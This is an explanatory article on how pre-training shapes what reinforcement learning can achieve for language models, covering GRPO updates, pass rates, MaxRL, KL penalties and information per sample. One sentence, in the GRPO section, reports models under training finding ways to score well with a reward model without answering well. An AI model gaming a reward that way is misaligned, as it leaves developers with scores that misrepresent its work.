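# How pre-training shapes what reinforcement learning can do for language models

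## How is a language model trained with reinforcement learning after pre-training?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers first pre-train it to predict what comes next in trillions of words of web pages, books and code, which is usually the most expensive stage. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later. The model writes several answers to the same question, a program checks each one, and an update to the network makes the correct answers more likely. Because this kind of RL uses only the model's own answers, it can make correct answers common if pre-training has left them within reach, but it has nothing to reward if the model never produces one. Much of the research on how the two stages interact is about which answers count as within reach and how much computation RL needs to produce them.

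### Pre-training, loss and compute

A model handles text as tokens, which are chunks of characters. A common word is often one token, and a rare word is often several. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. During pre-training, an optimiser changes the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next in the text. The penalty at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token, which is about 0.69 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. The pre-training loss is the average penalty on text that the developers held back from training, and lower is better.

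To write an answer, software repeats the same prediction in a loop. It draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. RL needs this randomness so that the model can give different answers to the same question, some right and some wrong. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so raising the tokens' probabilities also raises the answer's.

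Researchers measure the cost of training in FLOPs, floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Pre-training a model with N parameters on T tokens takes roughly 6NT of them. For a given number of FLOPs, then, a developer can have a bigger network or more text, and until 2022 most chose the bigger network. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested that choice by training over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the final loss with a simple formula:

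L(N, T) = E + A/N^α + B/T^β

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the network's finite size, and the third is the loss added by a finite amount of training. If 6NT is fixed, the loss is lowest where αA/N^α equals βB/T^β. The fitted exponents α and β are about equal. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that this makes the best ratio of tokens to parameters nearly the same at every budget, so parameters and tokens should grow together.

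The commonly used ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter is named after Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their prediction. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOPs by the 6NT formula. Gopher, an earlier model with a similar compute budget, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher across a large range of tests.

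Developers no longer follow the Chinchilla rule. Because a small model takes less compute to run, they keep training it long after a larger one would have been a better use of the same FLOPs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this practice as deliberate overtraining. According to *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), recent production systems use hundreds to thousands of tokens per parameter. The Chinchilla rule also doesn't account for RL. It minimises pre-training loss for a fixed pre-training budget, whereas the main use of compute in RL is sampling answers, according to Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) in *IsoCompute Playbook*. Sampling also takes less compute with a smaller model.

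### From the base model to RL

Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text and so does not always answer a question. Given an exam question, the model may solve it or write the next question on the exam.

Many developers now follow general pre-training with mid-training, which is more next-token prediction on selected data. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) acknowledges that the term has no standard definition, but the data are usually weighted towards code, mathematics and instruction-formatted text, mixed with some of the general pre-training data. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The model imitates worked solutions and learns to reason step by step before giving an answer. RL is usually the last stage.

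In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published every step of this sequence for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. They pre-trained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mid-trained them on 100 billion, and then trained them on another 50 to 100 billion tokens of long documents. They then applied SFT, preference tuning (in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers), and finally RL. The smaller Olmo 3 model, with 7 billion parameters, was pre-trained on about 850 tokens per parameter, more than forty times the Chinchilla ratio. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same order of stages for a model pre-trained on 7.1 trillion tokens and mid-trained on about 100 billion.

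Post-training uses far fewer tokens than pre-training, but it can take a substantial share of the total training time. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts post-training for the Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of pre-training. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the team took about 47 days to produce the base model and about 9 more for SFT, preference tuning and RL, including repeated runs to find good settings. They then continued the best RL run for another 21 days, on fewer processors, because the model was still improving.

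Some teams skip SFT before RL. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied RL directly to the base model of DeepSeek-V3 because they hypothesized that human-written reasoning would limit what the model could discover. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, reasoned well, but its answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The team therefore began training DeepSeek-R1 with SFT on a few thousand examples, then alternated RL and SFT.

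Even when RL starts "directly from the base model", that model may have been trained on more than ordinary prose. The Olmo and Instella teams both use the name "Base" for a model that has already been through mid-training and a further stage that lets it handle longer texts, and the Olmo mid-training data deliberately include instructions and written-out reasoning. DeepSeek-V3's base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens with a large share of mathematics and code, and the team noticed that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. They credit this exposure for the base model's ability to "generate plausible solution candidates", from which RL then picks out the good ones.

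### One GRPO update, step by step

Many of the recent experiments on RL for language models use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* as a form of an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), that needs fewer computing resources. PPO trains a second network, typically about as large as the language model, to estimate how well an answer is likely to score, and compares the answer's score with that estimate. GRPO drops the second network and instead samples several answers to the same question, then compares each answer's score with the group's average.

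Suppose the group size n is 8, the setting in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026). One update then goes like this:

1. The training program picks a question with a checkable answer, say 17 × 24.
2. The current model writes eight complete answers, reasoning included. Each one is a rollout.
3. A checker compares each final answer with 408 and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Two rollouts got there, so the rewards are two 1s and six 0s.
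4. The program subtracts the group's mean, 2/8 = 0.25. That leaves +0.75 for a correct rollout and −0.25 for a wrong one.
5. It divides by the group's standard deviation, √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. The results are the advantages: +1.73 for each correct rollout and −0.58 for each wrong one.
6. An optimiser changes the parameters so as to raise the probability of every token in the correct rollouts, with weight 1.73, and lower the probability of every token in the wrong ones, with weight 0.58.

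In practice one update covers many questions at once, each with its own group.

The advantages in a group always add up to zero (here 2 × 1.73 against 6 × 0.58, allowing for rounding), so a group never pushes all of its rollouts up or all of them down. If all eight rollouts are wrong, the mean reward is 0, and if all eight are correct, it is 1. In both cases every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update from rewards. Some variants of GRPO discard such groups. The variant in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps a group only if it contains at least one right answer and one wrong one.

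Step 6 is crude because the checker scores only the final answer, so every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. Training therefore reinforces a blunder if the rollout recovers and reaches the correct answer, and it discourages all ten lines of a wrong rollout even if only the tenth contains a mistake. Over many rollouts, sound lines should appear more often in correct answers than in wrong ones, and the method relies on that statistical difference. Shao and colleagues also tried scoring each reasoning step separately, which worked better than scoring only the outcome but requires a second model to judge the steps.

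In symbols, and leaving out refinements, the update is

θ ← θ + η · (1/n) · Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

where θ stands for the parameters, η for the step size, x for the question, yᵢ for the i-th rollout, Aᵢ for its advantage and π(yᵢ | x) for the probability that the model gives to that rollout. Take away the Aᵢ and this is the ordinary SFT update. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, make a good deal of the resemblance: most RL on language models, in their account, looks like supervised learning on text that the model wrote itself. They draw the obvious consequence as well. If neither the base model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer, no cleverness in the algorithm will help.

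GRPO as DeepSeek uses it also includes clipping and a KL penalty. Clipping stops an update from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved a set distance from its value at sampling time. This matters because teams often make several updates from one batch of rollouts. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) penalty subtracts from the objective an amount that grows as the model's probability distribution moves further from that of a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself.

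*DeepSeekMath* used a trained reward model and sampled 64 answers per question. GRPO raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. *DeepSeek-R1* made the combination of GRPO and verifiable rewards famous. A verifiable reward is one that a fixed program assigns, by matching a final answer or running code against tests. The team avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because, over a long run, the model being trained tends to find ways to score well without answering well. R1-Zero's training used 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions per update, for 10,400 updates, or about 5.3 million rollouts in total. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

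We can't tell from these two runs whether the far larger base model behind R1-Zero explains the difference between a gain of 5 points and one of 62, because the runs also differ in reward, length, benchmark and whether SFT came first. Isolating the effect of pre-training takes experiments that hold everything else fixed.

### Pass rates, and what an average hides

The pass rate p of a question is the probability that a single rollout on it is correct. It depends on both the question and the model, and it may not match how hard people find the question. Cheng and colleagues, for instance, sorted their training questions by how often one model answered them correctly in 16 attempts. Questions with 30% to 60% of attempts correct went into the easy set, and those with at most one correct attempt went into the hard set.

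A related quantity is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k rollouts is correct. All k fail with probability (1−p)^k, so for a single question

pass@k = 1 − (1−p)^k

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, give three programming problems that their model Codex solved with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. A single attempt at either of the last two would usually fail. The chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds, called pass@8, is nearly 1 for the easiest problem, 0.77 for the middle one and 0.04 for the hardest. With a hundred attempts, the chance for the hardest rises to 0.39. Pass@8 is also the chance that a GRPO group of eight contains at least one correct rollout, so a group on the hardest problem would contain none about 96% of the time.

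In practice nobody knows p exactly. Putting the observed success rate into the formula gives a biased estimate, so Chen and colleagues draw more samples than they need (200 per problem) and compute the chance that a random k of them would include a correct one. The correction can be large for small samples. In the group above, with two correct out of eight, the plain formula gives a pass@4 of 0.68 and the corrected one gives 0.79.

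Benchmark scores average over questions, which can hide the spread of pass rates that matters for RL. The three Codex problems have a mean pass rate of 0.36. If each had that pass rate, eight attempts would solve 97% of such problems, but the true figure for these three is 60%, because Codex almost never solves one of them. Across the whole test of 164 problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. If every problem had a pass rate of 28.8%, a hundred samples would have been enough to solve essentially all of them, so the 30% that stayed unsolved must consist largely of problems with pass rates at or near zero. Two models with the same average could therefore be very different starting points for RL. One might have middling pass rates everywhere, while the other always solves some questions and never solves the rest. The second would produce almost nothing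 but unanimous groups.

### Three meanings of "balance"

The right balance between pre-training and RL can refer to any of three quantities. One is the pass rate at which the model learns fastest. This rate depends on how the update weighs right and wrong answers, and it matters when choosing which questions to train on.

A KL penalty can also halt further gains, at the pass rate where its pull towards the reference model becomes as strong as the push from the rewards. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyses an idealised version of GRPO and proves that this pass rate is higher than the reference model's. This limit exists only when training includes a KL penalty. Cheng and colleagues kept the penalty for their easy questions but removed it for the hard ones, where it made training unstable.

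The best division of compute is the share of all training FLOPs that should go to RL. A 50% share is unrelated to a 50% pass rate, though people could call either one the balance point.

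## Why must the model already be right some of the time, and when does it learn fastest?

A group in which every rollout is wrong contributes nothing to a GRPO update, so a question can teach the model something only if the model sometimes answers it correctly. How much it teaches depends on how often. In a large group the share of correct rollouts is close to the pass rate p, so the mean reward is about p and the standard deviation about √(p(1−p)). Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives

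advantage of a correct rollout = √((1−p)/p)

advantage of a wrong rollout = −√(p/(1−p))

At p = 0.5, a correct answer has an advantage of +1 and an incorrect one −1. At p = 0.01 the advantages are +9.95 and −0.10, and at p = 0.99 they are +0.10 and −9.95. Mroueh explains that GRPO strongly reinforces rare successes and barely penalizes failures while the model mostly fails, then mainly discourages the remaining failures once the model mostly succeeds.

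The large advantage of a rare success doesn't fully make up for its rarity. Correct rollouts are a fraction p of the total, where p is the pass rate, so their combined weight is p × √((1−p)/p), which equals √(p(1−p)). Wrong rollouts have the same combined weight with the opposite sign. The size of this weight is 0.5 at a pass rate of 0.5, about 0.1 at a pass rate of 0.01, and zero at a pass rate of 0 or 1.

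On hard questions, small groups produce smaller updates on average than the formula predicts. With eight rollouts, the only success in a group has an advantage of √7 ≈ 2.65, however unlikely it was, and many groups contain no success. According to *ThinkPrior* (2026), a group of eight contains both right and wrong answers 99% of the time at p = 0.5 but only 34% of the time at p = 0.05. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) calculated the average update exactly for a simple model. At p = 0.05, the average update from a group of eight is 54% of what the large-group formula predicts.

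A model can have a pass rate near zero even on a question it is able to solve. In *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model solved reliably, cut one of its correct solutions partway through, and replaced roughly the next tenth with a plausible passage containing a mistake. At first, the model almost never recovered when it had to continue from there, so GRPO had very little to reinforce.

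### A one-parameter model

The size of the advantages doesn't settle how fast the model learns, because the same push moves p further at some pass rates than at others. A toy model makes this easier to see. It is an illustration, and no real network is this simple. Suppose there is one question and one parameter z, and the pass rate is the logistic function of z:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here p is the probability of a correct answer and z is its log-odds, log(p/(1−p)). z is 0 when p is 0.5, −4.6 when p is 0.01 and −9.2 when p is 0.0001. The slope dp/dz is p(1−p), so the curve of p against z is nearly flat when p is close to 0 or 1.

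Here z follows the exact gradient, as if each update averaged over infinitely many rollouts. The plain policy gradient maximizes p, so z moves at the rate p(1−p). GRPO divides this by the standard deviation, so the rate becomes √(p(1−p)). Maximum likelihood on correctness maximizes log p, so the rate is p(1−p)/p, or 1−p.

The time to climb from one pass rate to another is the integral of dz divided by that rate:

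| | Rate of change of z | Time from p = 0.0001 to 0.5 | From 0.01 to 0.5 | From 0.5 to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | p(1−p) | about 10,000 | 108 | 108 |
| GRPO | √(p(1−p)) | 200 | 20 | 20 |
| Maximum likelihood | 1−p | 10 | 5.6 | 103 |

The units are arbitrary because a developer can change the step size, so the useful comparison is along a row. When the starting pass rate p is low, the time to reach a pass rate of one half grows roughly as 1/p for the plain gradient, as 2/√p for GRPO and as 1 + log(1/p) for maximum likelihood. If the starting pass rate is 100 times lower, the plain gradient takes about 93 times as long, GRPO takes 10 times as long and maximum likelihood takes less than twice as long.

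Both p(1−p) and √(p(1−p)) peak at a pass rate of 50%, which is why the common advice is to train on questions with that pass rate. *Prompt replay* (2026) gives the standard argument for the plain gradient, that the strength of the update scales with the variance of the reward, p(1−p). GRPO's signal falls more slowly away from the peak. At a pass rate of 10%, it is 60% of its maximum, compared with 36% for the plain gradient, which is why *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) describes GRPO's normalisation as widening the favourable range.

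The signal for maximum likelihood grows as the pass rate falls, so it is strongest on questions the model almost never gets right. The pass rate still rises slowly on those questions because the logistic curve is so flat there. Multiplying the signal by the curve's slope gives how fast the pass rate rises, p(1−p)², which is highest at p = 1/3. So even in the toy model, the best pass rate for learning depends on the objective and on whether one measures progress in z or in p.

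The table doesn't count rollouts. Maximum likelihood keeps a strong signal at low p because it averages over correct answers only, but the model has to sample those answers first. Finding one takes 1/p attempts on average, or 10,000 at a pass rate of 0.0001. If each update waits for one correct rollout, the total number of rollouts is the integral of (1/p) × dz/(1−p), the same integral that gave the figures of 108 and 10,000 for the plain gradient. Maximum likelihood therefore reduces the number of updates in this mathematical model without reducing the number of rollouts.

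A fixed group size slows GRPO in a similar way. When the pass rate p is far below 1/n, where n is the group size, nearly every informative group has a single success, and the average signal is √(n−1) × p instead of √p. With groups of eight, raising the pass rate from 0.0001 to one half takes about 3,800 units instead of 200. At pass rates near zero, GRPO is therefore only a constant factor better than the plain gradient, and learning slows in proportion to the pass rate.

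Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 of these logistic questions, each with its own parameter. GRPO improved performance on the hardest ones, while Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, stalled on them. The simulation confirms that the algebra holds with small groups and random sampling, but not that language models behave this way, because the questions were built to follow the logistic model.

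### Which function of the pass rate each algorithm maximises

Davis and Recht reached a result that holds for any network and doesn't need the logistic curve. They considered algorithms that sample answers, weight each one and then make a supervised update on the weighted answers. They showed that, for a broad class of weights, such an algorithm performs gradient ascent on the average of h(p) over questions, where h is an increasing function determined by the choice of weights.

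If correct answers get weight 1 and wrong ones weight 0, h(p) is p itself. If the algorithm keeps only the correct answers and averages over them, h(p) is close to log p. For GRPO, h(p) is close to 2 arcsin √p. The gradient of h(p) is h′(p) times the gradient of p, and GRPO multiplies the gradient of p by 1/√(p(1−p)) when it divides the rewards by their standard deviation. That factor is the derivative of 2 arcsin √p. The match is exact only for large groups and without the small constant that implementations add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

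These functions determine how much an improvement on one question counts relative to an improvement on another. Suppose one question's pass rate rises from 0.01 to 0.02 and another's rises from 0.50 to 0.51. Under the plain gradient, the two improvements count equally. Under GRPO, the first counts about 4 times as much as the second, and under maximum likelihood, 35 times as much. But GRPO's function is symmetric, so a step from 0.98 to 0.99 counts as much as the step from 0.01 to 0.02. Under maximum likelihood, the step from 0.98 to 0.99 counts about half as much as the one from 0.50 to 0.51.

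Bay and Yearick applied the formulas to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates. They calculated that dividing by the standard deviation raises the share of the weight on the hardest and easiest problems from 13.9% to 24.7%.

Davis and Recht note that dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation gives a function close to the log-odds. In the one-parameter model the log-odds equal z, so the signal is the same at every pass rate and there is no best difficulty.

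They think the differences matter little. With a single question, maximizing any increasing function of p is the same problem as maximizing p. With many questions, a flexible enough model that trains to completion gets every answer right whichever function it maximizes. They liken the choice to picking between two standard loss functions for classifiers, neither of which is best on every task, and they see no reason to prefer any h to p itself. They admit that the practical effect with many questions is hard to predict. Their argument is strongest for the end of training, but real runs stop well before every question is solved, and the toy model suggests that the amount of training needed can differ by orders of magnitude between functions.

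A developer may also care about pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. In *Prompts Live on an Arc*, Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues (2026) measured pass rates on the scale arcsin √p, where GRPO's updates are nearly uniform. They found that the gradient of pass@k is largest for questions with a pass rate of p = 1/(2k), which is 50% for a single attempt and about 6% for eight. On the log-odds scale of the one-parameter model, the peak would be at 1/(k+1), or 11% for eight attempts. On both scales, the questions that matter most for raising pass@k get harder as k grows.

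Okonkwo and colleagues used this idea to build a question sampler that moves its target towards harder questions as long as enough groups remain mixed. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, for 300 updates and averaged its accuracy over six benchmarks. Choosing questions uniformly gave 34.8%, and a rival sampler that favours pass rates near 50% did only slightly better, at 35.1%. Their sampler gave 37.0% with the same number of rollouts. The two samplers also estimate pass rates differently, so the moving target may not account for the whole difference between them.

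### MaxRL, and what happens with more rollouts

Exact maximum likelihood is infeasible when correct answers are rare, but an algorithm can approximate it. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the fact that the gradient of log p equals the gradient of pass@1, plus half the gradient of pass@2, plus a third of the gradient of pass@3, and so on. The plain policy gradient keeps only the first term, while the paper's algorithm, MaxRL, keeps as many as the group size allows.

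MaxRL changes one line of GRPO's code so that it divides by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. For a group with two correct rollouts out of eight, the mean is 0.25, so the advantages are +3 for correct rollouts and −1 for incorrect ones, where GRPO would give +1.73 and −0.58. With one correct out of eight, MaxRL gives +7 and −1.

With n rollouts, MaxRL follows the first n−1 terms of the series. In the one-parameter model its signal is therefore

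(1−p) × (1 − (1−p)^(n−1))

For n = 2 this is the plain policy gradient, with its peak at a pass rate of 50%. The peak moves down to about 26% for 8 rollouts, 17% for 16 and 4% for 128. With the plain gradient, adding rollouts only makes the estimate less noisy, but in MaxRL it also changes the objective.

MaxRL differs from true maximum likelihood by the second factor in the formula, which is smallest for questions with the lowest pass rates. At 16 rollouts, a question with a pass rate of 0.01 gets 14% of its maximum-likelihood gradient, while one with a pass rate of 0.5 gets essentially all of it. *SERA* (2026) points out that this unevenness can change the direction of a batch's combined update, and proposes using more rollouts on the harder questions.

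The first test of MaxRL used image classification, where ordinary supervised training is exact maximum likelihood and so gives a standard for comparison. Each guess by the classifier counted as a rollout and earned a reward if it was right. An untrained network is right about 0.1% of the time on the ImageNet dataset. Starting from there, the plain policy gradient made no progress, even with very many guesses per image. GRPO improved with more guesses but still fell short of supervised training, while MaxRL came close to it with 1,024 or more guesses per image.

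They also measured the size of the gradient on 1,000 individual images, drawing 131,072 guesses for each to remove most of the sampling noise. GRPO's gradients were largest for images with a pass rate near one half, while those of MaxRL and supervised training were largest near zero. The one-parameter model's curves have the same shapes, √(p(1−p)) for GRPO and 1−p for the other two, so its results carry over at least partly to a real network with millions of shared parameters.

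Two further experiments used small language models. In the first, a transformer with about 3 million parameters learned to write out paths through mazes, with 128 rollouts per maze and 20,000 training steps. In the second, the 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 trained for 50 passes over GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. PKPO, one of the comparison methods, optimises pass@16 directly.

| | Maze, pass@1 | Maze, pass@256 | GSM8K, pass@1 | GSM8K, pass@1024 |
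|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.6% | 43.0% | 29.3% | 48.8% |
| PKPO | 74.5% | 77.9% | 30.7% | 75.9% |
| MaxRL | 84.4% | 94.3% | 33.2% | 83.4% |

On GSM8K, MaxRL beats GRPO by 4 points with a single attempt and by 35 points with 1,024 attempts, as expected from an objective that puts more weight on rare successes. MaxRL was slower at first. GRPO reached its best single-attempt accuracy after about 10 passes over the data, and MaxRL overtook it only at around 30. This may be because maximum likelihood is slow to eliminate the remaining errors on questions the model already gets mostly right, as the last column of the earlier table shows, but the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

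The objective an algorithm maximises clearly affects the outcome, but maximising the benchmark's own metric isn't necessarily the best way to score well on it. MaxRL beat PKPO at pass@16 on both tasks (92.2% against 76.7% on the mazes), although PKPO was maximising pass@16. MaxRL also beat the plain policy gradient at pass@1, which the plain policy gradient maximises.

The single-attempt gains are harder to see with larger models. The team trained the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base models for 1,000 steps with 16 rollouts per question. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO at pass@1 on four mathematics benchmarks, although it trailed early in training on the smaller model. The gain was again clearer over many attempts. Given 4,096 tries at each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 27 after training with MaxRL and 23 after training with GRPO.

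*ANCORA* (2026), which describes a system that trains a model partly on questions it generates itself, reports no large or consistent difference in final performance between dividing by the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The paper calls these early runs exploratory and uncontrolled, so they are weaker evidence than the MaxRL comparisons, but they suggest that the benefit may not appear in every setting.

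### Where a KL penalty stops the climb

Without a KL penalty, nothing in the one-parameter model stops p from approaching 1. Mroueh adds the penalty, with strength β, and studies where repeated GRPO ends up. Each iteration of his idealised version does much more than one update, because it computes the two advantages from the current pass rate p and then finds the best possible model for those advantages, given the penalty.

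The solution has a simple form. It takes the reference model's distribution over answers, multiplies the probability of every correct answer by one factor and of every wrong answer by another, and rescales so that the total is 1. The gap between the two advantages is 1/√(p(1−p)), so the odds of a correct answer after the iteration are

new odds = reference odds × exp(1/(β√(p(1−p))))

If the reference pass rate is 0.1 (odds of 1 to 9) and β = 1, the gap starts at 3.33. The first iteration therefore multiplies the odds by e^3.33, or about 28, which raises the pass rate to 0.76. The second iteration also multiplies the reference odds, but the gap at p = 0.76 is only 2.33, so the multiplier is about 10 and the pass rate falls to 0.53. The third iteration gives 0.45, and after small corrections the pass rate settles near 0.453. This is the fixed point, the pass rate that an iteration leaves unchanged.

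The formula shows why every fixed point in Mroueh's theorem is above the reference pass rate, as long as that rate is neither 0 nor 1. Each iteration multiplies the reference odds by an exponential that is always greater than 1, so the new odds are higher than the reference odds, even when they are lower than in the previous round. If the reference pass rate is 0, the odds are also 0, and multiplying them leaves the pass rate at 0 in every round.

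A language model gives every string of tokens some probability, however tiny, so its chance of producing a correct answer is never exactly zero. In practice, a pass rate is effectively zero when it is so low that no rollout ever succeeds. The theorem doesn't distinguish a rate of one in a billion from one in ten, because it assumes exact expectations, which don't depend on finding a correct answer by sampling. It also leaves out clipping and assumes that the model can represent any distribution over answers, so that each iteration can reach its optimum.

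Those assumptions can produce strange predictions. With β still at 1 but a reference rate of 0.01, the recursion jumps to 0.996 on the first iteration and then goes to 1, so a model that starts out ten times worse is predicted to end up better. This happens because the exact advantage for a correct answer is 9.95, which makes the first iteration multiply the odds by about 23,000. With a group of eight, the gap between the two advantages can never exceed 3.02, so a jump this large could not happen. Mroueh notes that a question can have several fixed points and that 1 is almost always among them. Convergence is guaranteed only if the starting point is close enough to the fixed point and the penalty is strong enough.

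He tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K and sampling 50 answers to each of the 1,319 test questions. The average pass rate rose from 21% to 37.5% after one pass through the training data. Pass rates on some questions climbed quickly to 1, while others oscillated, which the recursion also allows. Pass rates hardly changed on questions with no correct answer among the first 50.

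This match is rough at best. At the run's β = 0.1, the recursion puts the fixed point within a millionth of 1 for any question that the reference model got right even once in 50 tries, so the penalty probably didn't hold the average at 37.5%. Limited training and imperfect generalisation are more likely causes, and Mroueh attributes the remaining distance from the predicted fixed points to computational and statistical errors. Also, 50 failures don't establish a pass rate of zero, because a question with a true pass rate of 5% would produce 50 failures in a row about 8% of the time.

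### When questions share parameters

Both the one-parameter model and Mroueh's recursion treat each question separately. In a language model, every question uses the same network, so an update for one question changes the pass rates of others. For a small step on question A, the change in the pass rate of question B is approximately

η × h′(p_A) × (∇p_A · ∇p_B)

where η is the step size, h′ is the weight that the algorithm's objective gives to A, and the last part is the dot product of the two gradients. If the two questions call for similar changes to the parameters, the dot product is positive and B improves. If they call for opposing changes, it is negative and B gets worse.

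The positive case matters for questions with pass rates near zero. The model may learn nothing from such a question directly and still get better at it by learning from easier ones. Mroueh's experiment gives clear evidence that learning carries over between questions. The 1,319 test questions were not in the training set, so all the improvement on them came from updates for other questions. If each question had its own parameter, the pass rates on the test questions would not have changed.

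The GSM8K run in the MaxRL paper also gives some evidence of the negative case. By the end of training with GRPO or the plain policy gradient, the model answered most training questions correctly either every time or never. In the one-parameter model, training couldn't push a pass rate down to zero. Under Bay and Yearick's formula, each GRPO step in z equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is never negative, so even a small, unlucky group can't lower p.

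Interference between questions is an obvious explanation, and later experiments measure it directly. The distributions alone can't confirm it, because they don't track individual questions, and some questions with a pass rate of zero may have started there. MaxRL kept a broad spread of pass rates throughout the same training, so it still had many questions with mixed groups to learn from after GRPO had mostly run out of them.

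## How much information does reinforcement learning get compared with pre-training?

In information theory, learning that an event of probability q has happened gives −log₂(q) bits of information, so a fair coin toss gives 1 bit and a one-in-a-thousand event gives about 10. A reward that was certain in advance gives none, which is another way to see why a group of identical rewards teaches the model nothing. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the philosopher Toby Ord have both used this measure to argue that RL gets far less information from its compute than pre-training does.

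Patel splits the comparison into two factors:

bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample

RL gets few samples per FLOP because the model has to write a whole answer, often tens of thousands of tokens long, before the checker assigns one reward, whereas in pre-training every token is a sample. Patel's own contribution is mostly about the number of bits in each sample, which also favours pre-training when the model is weak.

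### Seeing the answer against hearing "right" or "wrong"

Suppose the answer is a single token, and the model gives the correct one probability p. Pre-training shows the model the correct token, which gives −log₂(p) bits. In RL the model guesses and finds out only whether the guess was right. On average that gives

H(p) = −p log₂(p) − (1−p) log₂(1−p)

bits, which is never more than 1.

| Pass rate p | Bits from seeing the right answer | Bits from a right-or-wrong reward |
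|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 16.6 | about 0.0002 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The top row roughly describes an untrained model picking at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. It would need about 300,000 guesses for a 95% chance of picking the right token at least once.

Patel plots the pass rate on a logarithmic scale, which makes RL look much worse. On a linear scale, the reward carries more than half a bit for pass rates between 0.11 and 0.89, or 78% of the range. On a logarithmic scale from 0.00001 to 1, the same pass rates take up only 18% of the axis, near the right-hand end. Patel's reason for using this scale is that every tenfold rise in the pass rate should take about the same compute, so a model spends most of its training at pass rates where the reward carries almost no information, and RL becomes informative only when the model is already fairly good.

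Scaling laws don't imply that every tenfold rise in p, the probability of the correct token, takes the same amount of compute. In the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, multiplying the training tokens by a given factor removes a given fraction of the loss that more data can remove, whereas a tenfold rise in p lowers the loss on that token by a fixed amount, 2.3. When a model is already good, it may make more sense to put the error rate on the logarithmic scale, which would stretch out the climb from 90% to 99.9% instead. A simpler form of Patel's conclusion still holds. On hard tasks the pass rate is tiny for most of training, however much compute it takes to raise it.

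Patel was also wrong to claim that RL gives more information than supervised learning once p is above 0.5. At p = 0.9 the two formulas give 0.47 bits for the reward and 0.15 for the label. But 0.15 is what the model learns when the token it expected is correct, while 0.47 is an average over right and wrong guesses. A fair comparison averages both. If the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, seeing the correct one gives 1.49 bits on average, while sampling a guess and learning whether it was right gives 0.91. The reward can never give more information than the label on average, because anyone who knows the guess and the correct answer can work out the reward. The two are equal when there are only two possible answers, since knowing that one is wrong identifies the right one. The table is still correct as an average for a model that guesses evenly among 1/p answers.

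### Long rollouts

Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that pre-training provides at most 16 bits of information per token at the start and about 3 bits for most of the run, once the model can predict much of the text. For RL on reasoning problems, Ord assumes rollouts of more than 10,000 tokens, which provide less than 0.0001 bits per token. Software tasks that take a person an hour or more need far longer rollouts, which Ord guesses are a million tokens or more. RL on these tasks would then provide less than one bit per million tokens, and Ord concludes that it has about a millionth as much information to learn from per FLOP as pre-training.

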